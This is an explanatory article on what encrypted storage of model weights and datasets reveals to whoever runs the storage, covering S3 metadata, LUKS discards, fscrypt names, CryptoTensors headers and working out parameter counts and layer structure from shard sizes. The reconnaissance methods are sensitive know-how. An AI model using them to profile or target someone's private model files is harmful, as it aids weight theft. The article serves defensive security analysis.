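# What encrypted storage reveals about AI model weights and training data to whoever runs the storage

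## Who controls the storage, and what an encrypted model looks like on disk

Encryption at rest keeps stored data scrambled so that only someone with the secret key can recover it. AI developers use it mainly for model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training, and for training data. Both are valuable and very large, and both are often stored on machines that someone else owns. Whoever runs those machines cannot read a well-encrypted file without the key, but can still see how many files there are, how large they are, when they change and which ones a program reads.

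The storage operator is whoever controls the disks, servers or storage service. This could be a cloud provider, a member of its staff, an intruder with staff access, or the administrator of a host machine. Metadata is everything about stored data other than its contents, including names, sizes, counts, timestamps, permissions, and records of reads and writes.

Models in service usually run on rented hardware. *CLOAKLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes how developers train on a few tightly managed clusters, then send identical copies of the finished model to data centres that other companies own. It lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral among the firms that give up physical control of the hardware this way. Some work before deployment also happens on rented machines. Meta pretrained Llama 3 on its own clusters but did some of the fine-tuning, annotation and evaluation on third-party clouds.

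### Weights, checkpoints and datasets as files

A model's weights are stored in tables of numbers called tensors, several to each layer of the network. Many open models use safetensors, a file format from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, the first eight bytes of a file give the length of a header, which lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position in readable text. The numbers follow, packed without gaps, so the length of the file is exactly eight bytes plus the lengths of the header and the numbers.

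Large models span several files, called shards. According to Hugging Face's *Instantiate a big model*, the company's software splits any model over 10 GB into shards of at most 5 GB by default and writes an index file that maps each tensor to its shard.

The worked calculations below all use one example model, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which Meta released in April 2024. It is an old model by now, but anyone can look up its exact sizes. The index file in Hugging Face's *Upload LlamaForCausalLM*, a copy that a third party saved from Meta's base model, gives a total of 141,107,412,992 bytes in 30 shards. Each parameter takes two bytes, so the model has 70,553,706,496 parameters. The configuration file in the same upload allows a check. Its dimensions imply 80 layers of 855,654,400 parameters, two vocabulary tables of 1,050,673,152, and one last list of 8,192:

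80 × 855,654,400 + 2 × 1,050,673,152 + 8,192 = 70,553,706,496

The 30 files together are 84,880 bytes larger than the index total because of their headers. The last shard contains a single tensor, the table that turns the model's output into words. It consists of 128 bytes of header followed by 2,101,346,304 bytes of numbers.

Encryption makes each of these files look like random bytes but barely changes its length, because the usual ciphers either preserve the length or add a small fixed amount. If the owner encrypts each shard separately, the example model on disk is thirty unreadable files, twenty-nine of them between 4.58 and 5.00 GB and one of 2.10 GB.

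A checkpoint, a copy of a model saved during training, is often much bigger than the finished weights. Training software usually saves the optimizer's state too, so that the run can resume after a crash. Adam, a common optimizer, keeps two running averages for every parameter. At four bytes each, they would add about 564 GB to the example model's checkpoint. Datasets are larger still. Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, or word fragments, drawn from a vocabulary of 128,256. A two-byte integer has only 65,536 possible values, which is too few for that vocabulary. A developer who stored each token as a four-byte integer would need at least 60 TB, also split into shards. The checkpoint and dataset sizes are calculations, not measurements of Meta's files.

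### Five places to encrypt, and who has the key

The term "encrypted at rest" does not specify who encrypted the model. There are five common places to encrypt it, and they differ most in who holds the key.

The storage provider can encrypt the data. Amazon's storage service, S3, encrypts each object as it writes it to disk and decrypts it for any authorised request. According to AWS's *Protecting data with server-side encryption*, S3 has automatically encrypted every new upload since January 2023. The customer can leave the keys to S3, keep them in Amazon's separate key-management service and follow their use in a log, or supply a key. Amazon turned off customer-supplied keys by default for new storage buckets in April 2026. Even with a customer-supplied key, S3 does the encrypting and decrypting, so the contents pass through Amazon's machines in readable form. Server-side encryption protects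 well against someone who steals a disk, but only the provider's internal controls protect the customer against the provider itself or an intruder deep enough inside the service.

A disk driver can encrypt every block below the file system, just before the block reaches the disk. LUKS, the standard disk encryption on Linux, works this way. The machine that has the disk mounted keeps the key in its memory. File-system encryption also keeps the key in that machine's memory, but it encrypts only chosen directories. With Linux's fscrypt, a program supplies a key for a directory, and the kernel then encrypts the names and contents of the files in it.

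The client can also encrypt before uploading. AWS's *Client-side and server-side encryption* explains that Amazon's encryption library gives every object its own key and protects that key with another that the customer chooses. S3 then handles the encrypted object like any other file, and Amazon never has the means to read it. The customer, as AWS's storage blog points out, must store the keys, control access to them and manage the encryption. *Securing Cloud File Systems with Trusted Execution* (Burke, Beugin and colleagues, 2023) argues that client-side encryption leaves secrets with people who may lose or leak them, and that it rules out services such as collaborative editing. The paper's own system, BFS, keeps the keys in a hardware-isolated area of the server. These objections have less force for weights than for office documents, because nobody edits a finished model collaboratively,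 and *CVM-STORE* (Sommer, Misono and colleagues, 2026) classes model weights as write-once files of gigabytes to terabytes.

Encryption can be applied inside the model file. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a format of the same name, built on safetensors, in which each tensor is encrypted with its own random key and a master key encrypts those keys. The header stays readable so that existing software can still locate the tensors. A separate server, the key broker, can release the master key to software that satisfies a policy written into the header. In that case, whoever runs the broker decides who can use the model, and Zhu and colleagues assume that the broker is trustworthy.

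### Confidential virtual machines, and why their disks are outside

Client-side and in-file encryption protect a model while it is stored, but a machine must hold the decrypted weights in memory to run it. If that machine is an ordinary rented virtual machine, the administrator of the physical host can read its memory, including any disk key held there.

A confidential virtual machine uses hardware to close this gap. The processor encrypts the machine's memory and blocks the host from reading or changing it. AMD, Intel and Arm all have versions. The hardware also produces attestation evidence, a signed statement of what software the virtual machine started with, which a remote owner can check before sending any secrets. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes how an AI service uses this evidence. The virtual machine fetches the encrypted model, presents its evidence, and receives the model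 key only if the evidence passes. The host can start and stop the service but cannot read the weights.

The processor protects the virtual machine's memory but not the disk, which is a separate device under the host's control. Sommer and colleagues explain that the disk cannot copy data directly into protected memory. Data going to or from storage instead passes through a bounce buffer, a region of memory shared with the host, so the host can read anything that the virtual machine has not already encrypted itself. A newer hardware standard, TDISP, lets a device prove its identity and exchange data directly with protected memory, but it is not yet widely available and does not protect data already on the disk.

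The virtual machine must therefore encrypt its own disk and keep the key in protected memory. It also needs a way to check whether the disk it gets back is the latest version. Today's confidential virtual machines have no built-in counter for this, so Sommer and colleagues keep one with a trusted outside party. Their storage system protects the contents of files, detects tampering and rejects old copies, but they say it does not hide file sizes or the pattern of reads and writes.

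Jain and colleagues report that most inference (running a finished model) takes place without confidential computing, which they say slows inference by roughly 10 to 20 percent. Even when operators use it, current graphics processors protect their memory with access controls but leave the weights there unencrypted, so someone with physical access to the chip might still recover them.

### Four attackers

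What an operator can learn depends on its access to the storage. A snapshot observer has the weakest useful access: one copy of the stored bytes, or several from different dates, with no view of the requests in between. A thief who takes a backup of a developer's encrypted checkpoints is a snapshot observer. Twelve monthly backups reveal more than one because they show which files changed. The Linux kernel documentation's *Filesystem-level encryption (fscrypt)* limits its confidentiality guarantee for file contents and filenames to a single offline compromise at one point in time.

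A persistent observer sees every read and write as it happens but changes nothing. For example, a cloud administrator with access to the storage service's request logs can see an inference server fetch the same thirty objects every time it starts. The customer cannot detect this observation from the stored data, because the administrator alters nothing.

An active operator, such as a malicious host running a confidential virtual machine, can also alter, replace, replay or withhold stored data. Burke and colleagues describe such a host answering a request with a block that the victim encrypted for a different place on the disk. Encryption alone does not detect the swap. A host can also bring back an old copy of the disk, which still passes its integrity checks. Sommer and colleagues note that rolling back model weights this way could restore a backdoor that the developer had already removed.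 In one attack on the LUKS2 disk format, altering the disk's header was enough to give the attacker access to the contents.

The last attacker is an operator colluding with another customer who has an account, some shared files, or permission to add data. For example, a data-labelling contractor with permission to upload to a developer's training bucket could add files of unusual, carefully chosen sizes, while a friend at the cloud provider watches when the training run reads them. Blackstone, Kamara and Moataz tested this kind of attack on encrypted document search in *Revisiting Leakage Abuse Attacks*. In their version, the attacker plants files and then watches how much data each search returns. They call any attacker who chooses part of the victim's data "active", even one who doesn't tamper with data already stored. Collusion comes last because it adds to whatever the operator could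 do alone. An operator who colludes but only watches is still weaker in one respect than a host that tampers with stored data.

### Leakage

Cryptographers define the leakage of a storage scheme as a function L(D, Q), where D is the stored data and Q = (q₁, …, qₜ) is the sequence of requests. Its output is everything the scheme lets the operator learn while working as designed. Blackstone and colleagues divide leakage into setup leakage, which the operator can learn from the encrypted data alone, and query leakage, which appears as requests arrive. A snapshot observer gets the setup leakage on each date a copy was made, while a persistent observer gets both kinds.

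A scheme leaks no more than its stated leakage, L(D, Q), if someone who knew only L(D, Q) could convincingly imitate everything the operator sees. So if two collections of files give the same value of L, the operator cannot tell them apart without breaking the cipher. This guarantee holds only if the operator follows the protocol. An operator who swaps blocks or replays old disks may learn more than L allows, because L describes only honest operation.

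Take three files from the example model. Shards 6 and 7 hold different weights but have the same length, 4,664,167,408 bytes, and shard 30 has 2,101,346,432. The owner encrypts each one before upload with a cipher that adds 28 bytes, and stores them under the random names a, b and c. A program later reads shard 6, then shard 30, then shard 6 again. The leakage depends on the scheme:

| Scheme | One snapshot shows | Watching the three reads adds |
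|---|---|---|
| Encryption only | Three files: 4,664,167,436, 4,664,167,436 and 2,101,346,460 bytes | The order a, c, a |
| Encryption, every file padded to 5 GB | Three files of equal length | The order a, c, a |
| Oblivious RAM with 4,096-byte blocks | Total capacity | Reads of 1,138,713, then 513,025, then 1,138,713 blocks |
| Oblivious RAM, every file padded to 5 GB | Total capacity | Three reads of 1,220,704 blocks each |

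Padding adds meaningless bytes to files of different lengths until they look the same. Oblivious RAM is a protocol that keeps reshuffling and re-encrypting blocks so that the operator cannot tell which one a program requested. In the first row, the operator cannot tell shard 6 from shard 7, because the snapshot would show the same three lengths if the owner had swapped them. The operator does learn that the program read one of the two long files twice. Oblivious RAM hides which file that was, but the amount of data fetched still reveals when the short file is read. Blackstone and colleagues built attacks based on the amount of data fetched that work against oblivious RAM as well as against simpler schemes.

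A storage operator can therefore learn something about a model even when its contents are encrypted. Under the usual definition of secure encryption, an attacker who sees the encrypted form of one of two equal-length messages cannot tell which of the two it was. The definition does not cover messages of different lengths or requests for stored files. A provider can truthfully advertise encrypted contents while its staff watch thirty files of familiar sizes load every morning. Some vendors disclose this kind of exposure. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, lists request timing, sizes and the model called among the residual risks of its confidential service in *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted*.

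Leakage is not always useful to an attacker, though. Blackstone and colleagues tested attacks that try to work out which keywords a client searched for in a collection of Enron emails. One attack, which used only document sizes, recovered at least a fifth of the searches for common keywords when the attacker already knew 5 percent of the documents. Its success fell sharply for rarer keywords, in some settings to zero. The researchers conclude that existing schemes can be good enough for some uses.

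Those measurements were made on email, so applying them to models is an inference. Blackstone and colleagues doubt that an attacker would often know most of a client's documents, and they regard a client who encrypts public data as a contrived case. But this is routine in AI, where a company that copies an open model to rented storage is encrypting files whose exact lengths anyone can look up. A developer with a private model is better protected, because the operator has no published list to compare against and must reason from the sizes alone.

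## What each kind of encryption leaves readable

Where a developer encrypts a model affects both who holds the key and how much is encrypted. A disk driver encrypts everything on a disk, including the file system's records of names and dates. A cloud provider encrypts the contents of each object but keeps a separate record of its name, size and date. Each model file also begins with a list of every tensor inside it, which some encryption tools deliberately leave readable.

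### Encryption by the storage provider

Amazon S3's server-side encryption covers "only the object data, not the object metadata", according to AWS's *Using server-side encryption with Amazon S3 managed keys (SSE-S3)*. The metadata includes the object's name, which in S3 is a whole path. Anyone who reads the name `medical-finetune/step-12000/model-00006-of-00030.safetensors` learns what the model is for, how far its training had progressed and how many shards it has.

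AWS's *Working with object metadata* lists the other details that S3 keeps for each object, including its size in bytes, the date it was created or last changed, its version, its tags and any notes the customer attached when uploading it. Customers can also turn on a service that gathers these details into searchable tables, along with updates, deletions and the account that made each request.

One item in the list, the ETag, is a short code that identifies a version of an object, and it can depend on the contents. If the customer uploads an object in one piece and uses S3's default encryption, the ETag is the MD5 digest of the data, a 16-byte fingerprint that anyone with the same file can compute. Someone who can list a bucket but cannot open its objects could therefore identify a public model file in it by matching the file's digest to an ETag. The comparison fails if the customer keeps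 the keys in Amazon's key-management service, and it is harder if the customer uploads the file in several parts, as upload tools commonly do with files of several gigabytes.

Google Cloud lets a customer choose the encryption key, but it uses that key only for an object's data and two checksums, one of them an MD5 digest. It encrypts the remaining metadata, including the object's name, with its own keys. After the customer destroys the chosen key, anyone with the right permissions can still list the objects, read most of their metadata and delete them. So a developer who destroys the key to a withdrawn model makes the weights unrecoverable but leaves the model's object names and most other metadata readable. Google Cloud divides the data and metadata in the same way when customers supply their own key. When the customer manages the key through Google's key service, ordinary object listings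 leave out the checksums.

According to Microsoft's *Explore Azure Storage security features*, Azure also encrypts all object metadata, and new storage accounts use Microsoft-managed keys by default. This hides object names from someone who steals a disk, but not from Microsoft.

The provider can read the contents anyway, so its access to names and dates is a smaller concern. The metadata matters more when someone has only partial access, such as an employee who runs billing reports or a thief whose stolen password lets them list files but not decrypt them.

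### Disk encryption and unused space

LUKS relies on a kernel driver called dm-crypt, which encrypts the file system's tables along with the files. A thief who copies a LUKS disk can read only a small header, which holds the cipher's name and protected copies of the key. The rest looks like random data, so nobody could count the example model's thirty shards or measure their sizes from that copy.

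An encrypted disk can still reveal which parts of it are empty. When a program deletes a file, the file system can help a solid-state drive work better by sending it a discard command, also known as TRIM, which lists the blocks no longer in use. Broz (2011) pointed out in *trim support (discard)*, a message to a Linux developers' mailing list, that these drives usually return zeroes for a discarded block, whereas an encrypted block looks random. Anyone who reads the raw disk can then tell which parts are in use.

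dm-crypt did not pass discards on at the time, and Broz expected the developers to add the feature only as an option that an administrator must turn on. That is what they did. Linux 3.1 introduced the option, and the kernel's documentation page *dm-crypt* gives ignoring discards as the default. It also warns that allowing them may reveal the type of file system and how much space is used. The type can show because each file system writes its tables at characteristic positions, and on a nearly empty disk those tables appear as islands of random data among the zeroes.

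Some Linux distributions have since favored speed over hiding which space is free. Fedora's *Enable TRIM pass down to encrypted disks* describes a change in Fedora 27, released in 2017, that turned on discards for newly installed disks in the older LUKS1 format. Its developers argued that most people with solid-state drives did not want to give up performance to hide free space. They accepted that a blank file system might leave clearly visible patterns on the encrypted disk, but stressed that the contents would stay secure. They left the kernel's default alone because changing it could have corrupted some disks that hide one encrypted volume inside another. Whether a LUKS disk reveals its free space therefore depends on its configuration, which an administrator can check by looking for `allow_discards` in the output of `dmsetup table`.

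On rented machines, the host can often see how much space is used without examining any blocks. A virtual machine's disk is commonly a sparse file on the host, which takes up room only for the blocks the virtual machine has written. In an example from codeblog (2012), a disk that looks like 10 GB from inside the virtual machine occupies 600 MB on the host. If a program in the virtual machine writes 8 GB of temporary data, the host's file grows by 8 GB and stays that large after the program deletes the data, unless discards pass through every layer and free the space.

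The codeblog example uses an unencrypted disk, but encrypting the disk from inside the virtual machine would not change how the host allocates space. If a developer copied the example model onto a fresh, encrypted 1 TB disk of this kind, the host's file would grow by about 141 GB. Deleting the model would shrink the file by about the same amount if discards were on. With discards off, the file would not shrink, so the host would see only the most space the disk had ever used. The developer could hide that too by filling the disk with random data before using it, but the disk would then take up the whole terabyte from the first day. These figures are calculations, not measurements from a real model server.

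### File-system encryption

fscrypt encrypts file names but leaves the file system's other metadata readable. According to the Linux kernel documentation, it does not protect file sizes, permissions, timestamps or extended attributes, and it does not hide the existence or location of holes in files.

Extended attributes are small labels that programs can attach to a file. The download tool curl, for example, has an option that saves a file's web address as one. A developer who used that option to download an open model into an fscrypt directory would leave the model's web address readable next to the encrypted weights.

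Holes are stretches of a file that contain only zeroes and take up no room on the disk. If a program creates a 60 TB file of training tokens at its full length and then fills it in piece by piece, someone who copies the disk halfway through could see which parts are still missing.

Before anyone has supplied the key on a running Linux system, users can still read encrypted files' metadata, list directories and delete files, according to an older version of the kernel documentation. The file names appear as encoded strings. A storage operator with access to the disk can read the same metadata and directory listings directly from the file system's tables.

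#### Encrypted file names

fscrypt also gives away a little about the names it encrypts. It first pads each name with zero bytes to a multiple of 4, 8, 16 or 32 bytes, depending on the settings. The Linux kernel documentation recommends 32, which hides the most and costs slightly more space. The name `model-00006-of-00030.safetensors` happens to be exactly 32 characters long, so at that setting all thirty shards have encrypted names of the same length, but so would any other file whose name has 32 characters or fewer.

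fscrypt also leaks information about similar names. If two names in a directory begin with the same 16 bytes, their encrypted forms generally begin alike too. This happens because fscrypt starts the encryption of every name in a directory from the same value, which makes lookups efficient. The default cipher mode then encrypts each name in 16-byte blocks, and each result depends on the blocks before it.

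The file names `medical-finetune-checkpoint-step-01000` and `medical-finetune-checkpoint-step-02000` share their first 34 characters, which is more than two full blocks. With 32-byte padding, the first 32 bytes of their encrypted names would be identical, so a thief could tell that the files belong to one series without learning what it is called. The shard names don't have this problem because the shard number falls within the first 16 characters. Two other cipher modes that fscrypt supports, HCTR2 and Adiantum, avoid it by scrambling the whole name at once.

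#### What fscrypt protects on a running machine

fscrypt does not guarantee that file contents stay secret or genuine if an attacker changes the file system and an authorised user later opens it. Once someone has loaded the key, only ordinary file permissions keep out other users of that machine. An attacker who can read the kernel's memory can then take the key, and one with full administrator rights can copy the decrypted files.

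Removing the key when nobody needs it helps, but the kernel cannot wipe the key of a file that a program still has open. Key removal would therefore do little for a server that keeps its weights file open for as long as it runs.

Some hardware can wrap the keys so that an intruder cannot use them after the machine is switched off. The Linux kernel documentation suggests that this might help against an attacker who has too little time or bandwidth to copy everything and hopes to decrypt the rest later. Model weights are more likely than most files to be too large to copy in time. At 100 megabits per second, the example model would take just over three hours to copy. If the owner cut an intruder off after one hour, the intruder would have about a third of the model and could not use the stolen key to decrypt a backup.

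The fscrypt documentation recommends dm-crypt for encrypting an entire file system with one key. An owner can also use both, so that dm-crypt hides file sizes and dates on a stolen disk while fscrypt gives each user a separate key.

### Encrypted folders on the client

A developer who does not trust the storage service can encrypt a folder before uploading it. The free programs gocryptfs, rclone crypt and Cryptomator do this one file at a time. They encrypt the contents and usually the file names, but the service can still see how many files there are, when they changed and how large they are.

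The storage operator can work out a file's exact original length, even though these programs make files slightly longer. rclone crypt, for instance, adds 32 bytes to each file and another 16 bytes for every 64 KiB block, including a partial last block. The last shard of the example model grows from 2,101,346,432 to 2,101,859,504 bytes, and the operator can calculate the first number from the second because the formula is public.

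Both gocryptfs and rclone crypt keep the shape of the folder tree and encrypt each name. In rclone crypt, the same name always has the same encrypted form under one key. If a developer saves twelve checkpoints in twelve folders, each with the same thirty shard names, the operator sees the same thirty strings twelve times. gocryptfs avoids this repetition by using a different random value in each folder. Cryptomator also rearranges the folders to hide which one was inside another, but the operator can still count the files in each.

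Amazon's client-side library encrypts each object separately and uploads it under whatever name the program gives it. A developer who wants to hide the names has to choose meaningless ones.

### Encryption inside the model file

All the methods so far encrypt a model as they would any other file. CryptoTensors, the format from Zhu and colleagues, encrypts the tensors inside a safetensors file but leaves their description readable.

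A safetensors file starts with an 8-byte field that stores N, the length of the header in bytes. The header is JSON text, and its entry for each tensor includes a start position a and an end position b, both counted from the end of the header. A program can load that tensor by jumping to byte 8 + N + a and reading b − a bytes, without reading the rest of the file.

Here is the entry for one tensor in the example model's final layer. The positions assume that it comes first in its file.

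```json
"model.layers.79.mlp.down_proj.weight": {
  "dtype": "BF16",
  "shape": [8192, 28672],
  "data_offsets": [0, 469762048]
}
```

The name includes the layer's number. Layers are numbered from zero, so the model has at least 80, and exactly 80 if no header contains a higher number. The shape gives the model's width, 8,192, which is the length of the list of numbers that each layer passes to the next. The other figure, 28,672, is the width of the larger calculation inside the layer. The number type, BF16, uses two bytes per number, so the data takes up 8,192 × 28,672 × 2 = 469,762,048 bytes, which matches the length in the last line.

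Another header entry gives the shape of the vocabulary table as 128,256 by 8,192, so the vocabulary has 128,256 word fragments. Within each layer, the table that produces "queries" has eight times as many rows as the one that produces "keys", so groups of eight query units share one key unit. Adding up the shapes across all thirty headers gives the exact number of parameters. In a mixture-of-experts model, where each word fragment passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, the entry names usually number those sub-networks too.

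#### How CryptoTensors works

CryptoTensors encrypts each tensor with AES-GCM, a standard cipher that also detects changes. It encrypts, or "wraps", the tensor's key with the master key and stores the wrapped key in the header under the tensor's name, along with the random starting value needed to decrypt the tensor and the tag needed to check it. It then signs the header.

To open the file, the loader fetches the signing key and checks the signature. It then checks that the machine meets the conditions in the file's policy, obtains the master key, and decrypts each tensor when a program first requests it. The signature lets the loader detect changes to the header but does not stop anyone from reading the header.

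The extra material is in the header, so the encrypted numbers take up exactly as much space as the originals. An ordinary safetensors program can open the file and find every tensor, but the numbers it loads are useless. Zhu and colleagues measured about 0.25 KB of extra header material per tensor. Their largest test model, Qwen3-32B, has 707 tensors and grew by 178 KB. At that rate, the 141 GB example model, which has 723 tensors, would grow by about 181 KB.

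One of the new header fields holds the address where the loader gets the keys, and it may include a chain of certificates, which often contain the owner's name. Another holds the access policy, which can include the identifiers of permitted devices. Someone who finds a CryptoTensors file on a rented disk might therefore learn who made it and where it is supposed to run, as well as the model's dimensions.

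Owners can also save time by encrypting only some of the tensors, and Zhu and colleagues suggest choosing the proprietary or fine-tuned ones. In their tests on Qwen3-8B, encrypting a tenth of the tensors made saving the model about 5 percent slower. But the header shows which tensors have wrapped keys, and therefore which parts the owner thought worth protecting. Anyone can also compare the unencrypted tensors with public models to find out which one the owner started from.

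#### Why the header is readable

Zhu and colleagues treat tensor names, shapes and number types as non-sensitive. Leaving them readable lets a program load one tensor without decrypting the whole file, which saves time. In their measurements, loading a single tensor of about 300 MiB, with the dimensions of the vocabulary table in the smallest test model, took 0.46 seconds in PyTorch, a machine-learning library. Loading every tensor took 2.0 seconds for that model and 95 seconds for Qwen3-32B.

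Even with the readable header, full encryption makes a model slower to load. Qwen3-32B took 108 seconds to load in Hugging Face's Transformers software, compared with 21 seconds unencrypted. In vLLM, a program for serving models to many users, it took 112 seconds encrypted and 8 seconds unencrypted. Most of the delay comes from copying data in memory. In one profile, decryption accounted for only 13.5 percent of the time. Once loaded, the model's speed barely changed.

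As Zhu and colleagues argue, encrypting the whole file as one piece, header included, would break existing tools and force a program to decrypt everything before it could use anything. A developer could instead encrypt the header separately, and the loader could decrypt it first and then fetch tensors one by one as before. The extra time should be negligible, because even the largest test model added only 178 KB of header, and reading the header of a 3.72 GB model took 0.3 milliseconds. The main drawback would be that ordinary safetensors programs and model-sharing sites could no longer read the file. The key server would also need some other way to read the policy before releasing a key. Zhu and colleagues did not test this design.

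How much the readable header matters depends on the model. A hospital that fine-tunes an open model has little reason to hide that it has 80 layers and a width of 8,192, since those figures are already public. Companies that build their own models often keep such details secret, and a format that leaves every tensor's shape readable reveals more than file encryption would. Such a company could still store CryptoTensors files on an encrypted disk or in an encrypted folder, which would hide the header from the storage operator while the files stayed there.

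### Names and paths

Developers tend to think of names as labels for their own use and forget to remove them. The clearest evidence comes from *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026), which examined 1,137 model files and bundles that Apple ships in its operating systems for jobs such as filtering text messages and predicting battery use.

These weights were not encrypted. The researchers' software recognised no encryption in any of the weight containers, and 368 of the items held readable parameters. The study therefore shows what a large, secretive company leaves in its model files, by accident or because it does not mind, rather than names leaking through encryption.

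Of the items, 166 store the network as a program in Apple's own intermediate language. All of them contain a token from Apple's internal model database and version details of the software that built them. Each build has a unique token, so an outsider can use the tokens to link releases or recognise a model that Apple has not announced. In three cases, the Apple TV copy of a model differed from the copy on other devices only in its token, so comparing the weights would not have shown that it was a separate build.

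One model's description also contained an internal storage path beginning with `s3://`, the prefix for a location in Amazon's S3. Agyemang and colleagues tried it against public S3 addresses and got only "not found" replies, though the path did show how Apple organises its storage. They reported the tokens and the path to Apple, which declined both reports because neither finding crossed a security boundary. The researchers agreed that the findings disclosed information without giving access.

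That seems right for files that Apple sends to millions of customers anyway. But a storage operator may also hold the files that the path refers to. An insider could use a path found in one shipped model to work out which of a customer's thousands of encrypted objects to copy or watch. The study did not test this inference.

Whole-file encryption would have hidden Apple's tokens and path, because both were inside the files. CryptoTensors would hide them only if they were among the encrypted numbers. Anything a training program writes in the free-text section of a safetensors header stays readable. Names outside the file, such as S3 object and folder names, stay readable even when the client encrypts all the contents. A developer can replace these names with random ones and keep a private index matching them to the originals. If the index were lost, the developer could rebuild it by decrypting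 each safetensors header, since the tensor names show where every shard belongs.

### The layers compared

The table shows what remains visible to someone who does not have the key. In the first row, the provider can read everything, so that row shows what is visible to someone who can see the provider's records but cannot decrypt the objects. "Structure" covers the arrangement of folders and of tensors inside a model. The last column applies only to someone who can watch the storage in use. dm-crypt and fscrypt expose the same reads of disk blocks, but fscrypt also leaves the file system's tables readable, so the operator can work out which file each block belongs to.

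| Layer | Names | Sizes | Counts | Timestamps | Structure | Access pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider-side encryption | Readable | Exact | Objects | Readable | Paths readable, tensors hidden | Which objects |
| dm-crypt/LUKS | Hidden | Disk capacity, and sometimes used space | Hidden | Hidden in a single copy | Hidden | Which blocks |
| fscrypt | Encrypted, with rounded lengths and some shared beginnings | Exact | Files and folders | Readable | Folders and holes visible, tensors hidden | Which blocks of which file |
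| Client-side encryption of single objects | Readable unless the owner changes them | Exact, after subtracting a known amount | Objects | Upload dates | Paths readable, tensors hidden | Which objects |
| gocryptfs, rclone crypt, Cryptomator | Encrypted by default | Exact, after subtracting a known amount | Files | Readable | Folder tree visible, except in Cryptomator; tensors hidden | Which files, and often which parts |
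| CryptoTensors | File and tensor names readable | Exact for each file and tensor | Files, tensors and layers | Readable unless another layer hides them | Every tensor's shape and type | Which tensors |

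## What file sizes reveal, and how much padding hides

Most of these kinds of encryption leave each file's exact length visible, or let the operator calculate it by subtracting a known amount. For a model, that length is nearly a direct measurement of its parameter count, which many companies keep secret because it gives a rough idea of what the model costs to train and run.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that identifies AI models from the sizes of their encrypted files. The claims about models below are therefore calculated from published file lengths, while the measurements come from software packages, videos, websites and home folders. The nearest study of encrypted models, *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020), extracted models from mobile apps after the apps had decrypted them. In one app it recovered six models of 200 to 800 KB but found only two encrypted files. The developer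 had encrypted each model, packed them into an archive and encrypted the archive too, so the number of files didn't match the number of models.

### From bytes to parameters

To estimate the size of a model, the operator adds up the files and divides by the number of bytes that each parameter takes:

parameters = total bytes ÷ bytes per parameter

At two bytes each, the example model's 141,107,412,992 bytes come to 70.55 billion parameters, and the headers are too small to affect that figure.

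This estimate could be wrong because it assumes two bytes per parameter. That is a common choice for released weights, but the operator cannot see the number type in an encrypted file. At four bytes per parameter, the same files would hold 35.3 billion parameters, and at one byte they would hold 141.1 billion. Developers also store one model in many forms. PromptLayer's *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-GGUF* describes copies of a later Llama model, with the same dimensions as the example model, that range from 16.75 GB to 141.12 GB. The 8-bit copy in Hugging Face's *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-FP8-dynamic* has 15 shards where the original has 30, so an operator who looked only at the file count could mistake it for a 35-billion-parameter model.

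Compressed copies don't always use a round number of bytes per parameter either. The 4-bit version in Hugging Face's *Meta-Llama-3.1-70B-Smaller-GPTQ / model.safetensors* is one file of 38.6 GB, or about 0.55 bytes per parameter. Files like this usually store scaling factors alongside the 4-bit numbers and keep some tensors at higher precision. An operator who divided the file size by half a byte would get 77.2 billion parameters, about 9 percent too many.

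Training checkpoints are a bigger source of error. They commonly store two bytes for the working copy of each parameter, four for a more precise copy and eight for Adam's two running averages. At 14 bytes per parameter, a checkpoint of the example model would take about 988 GB. Someone who mistook it for finished weights at two bytes per parameter would calculate 494 billion parameters. Even someone who recognised it as a checkpoint would get 82 billion by assuming 12 bytes per parameter, or 62 billion by assuming 16.

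An operator who holds both the checkpoint and the finished weights can better infer the precision from the ratio of their sizes. Here the ratio is 7 to 1, which fits a checkpoint with 14 bytes per parameter and finished weights with two. If the developer had released the model at one byte per parameter, the ratio would be 14 to 1. Because training software varies, neither ratio by itself proves the precision, but each rules out many combinations.

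The operator can also use the size of the training data to estimate how much computation the training took. Suppose the operator sees 60 TB of equal-sized shards and guesses that they hold four-byte tokens, which would mean 15 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so this run would need about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. The estimate assumes that the developer used all the data once. It also fails for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token.

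### Working out the architecture

Individual shard lengths reveal more than their total. In the example model, the last shard holds only the output vocabulary table. The operator can subtract the header from that shard's length and divide by two bytes per entry to get 1,050,673,152 entries. That number must equal the vocabulary size multiplied by the model's width.

Developers usually choose widths that divide neatly for the hardware. If the width is a multiple of 1,024 between 4,096 and 16,384, only five values divide evenly into the table:

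| Width | Vocabulary size |
|---|---|
| 4,096 | 256,512 |
| 6,144 | 171,008 |
| 8,192 | 128,256 |
| 12,288 | 85,504 |
| 16,384 | 64,128 |

The third row is correct. An operator who knew of Llama 3 would recognise its vocabulary size, 128,256, but even without that knowledge they would have only a short list of candidates.

Whoever runs the storage can infer the number of layers from repetition in the shard sizes. Hugging Face's software adds tensors to a shard until the next tensor would take it past the size limit, then starts a new shard. In most models the layers are identical in shape, so the shard sizes repeat in a cycle.

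Hugging Face's *Turbcat 8b* gives exact lengths for a fine-tuned version of Qwen2-72B-Instruct, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. (The title refers to a smaller sibling, but the files are those of the 72-billion-parameter version.) There are 31 shards. From the sixth onwards, a group of four lengths appears six times in a row:

4,964,101,384, then 4,781,637,328, then 4,781,670,320 twice

Each group adds up to 19,309,079,352 bytes and must hold a whole number of layers. The operator can subtract twice the size of the last file from the total for all 31 files, 145,412,517,800 bytes. This assumes that the last file is a vocabulary table and that a second table of the same size sits at the start of the model. That leaves 140,429,684,392 bytes of layers. Dividing this by the size of one group gives 7.27273, which is almost exactly 80 ÷ 11. So the model probably has 80 layers, with eleven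 in every four files, and each layer takes about 1.76 GB.

The configuration file in the same upload confirms the 80 layers. The division would also fit 160 layers of half the size, so the operator has a strong guess rather than a proof. But every number in that guess came from file lengths, which the operator could still see if the owner encrypted each shard separately.

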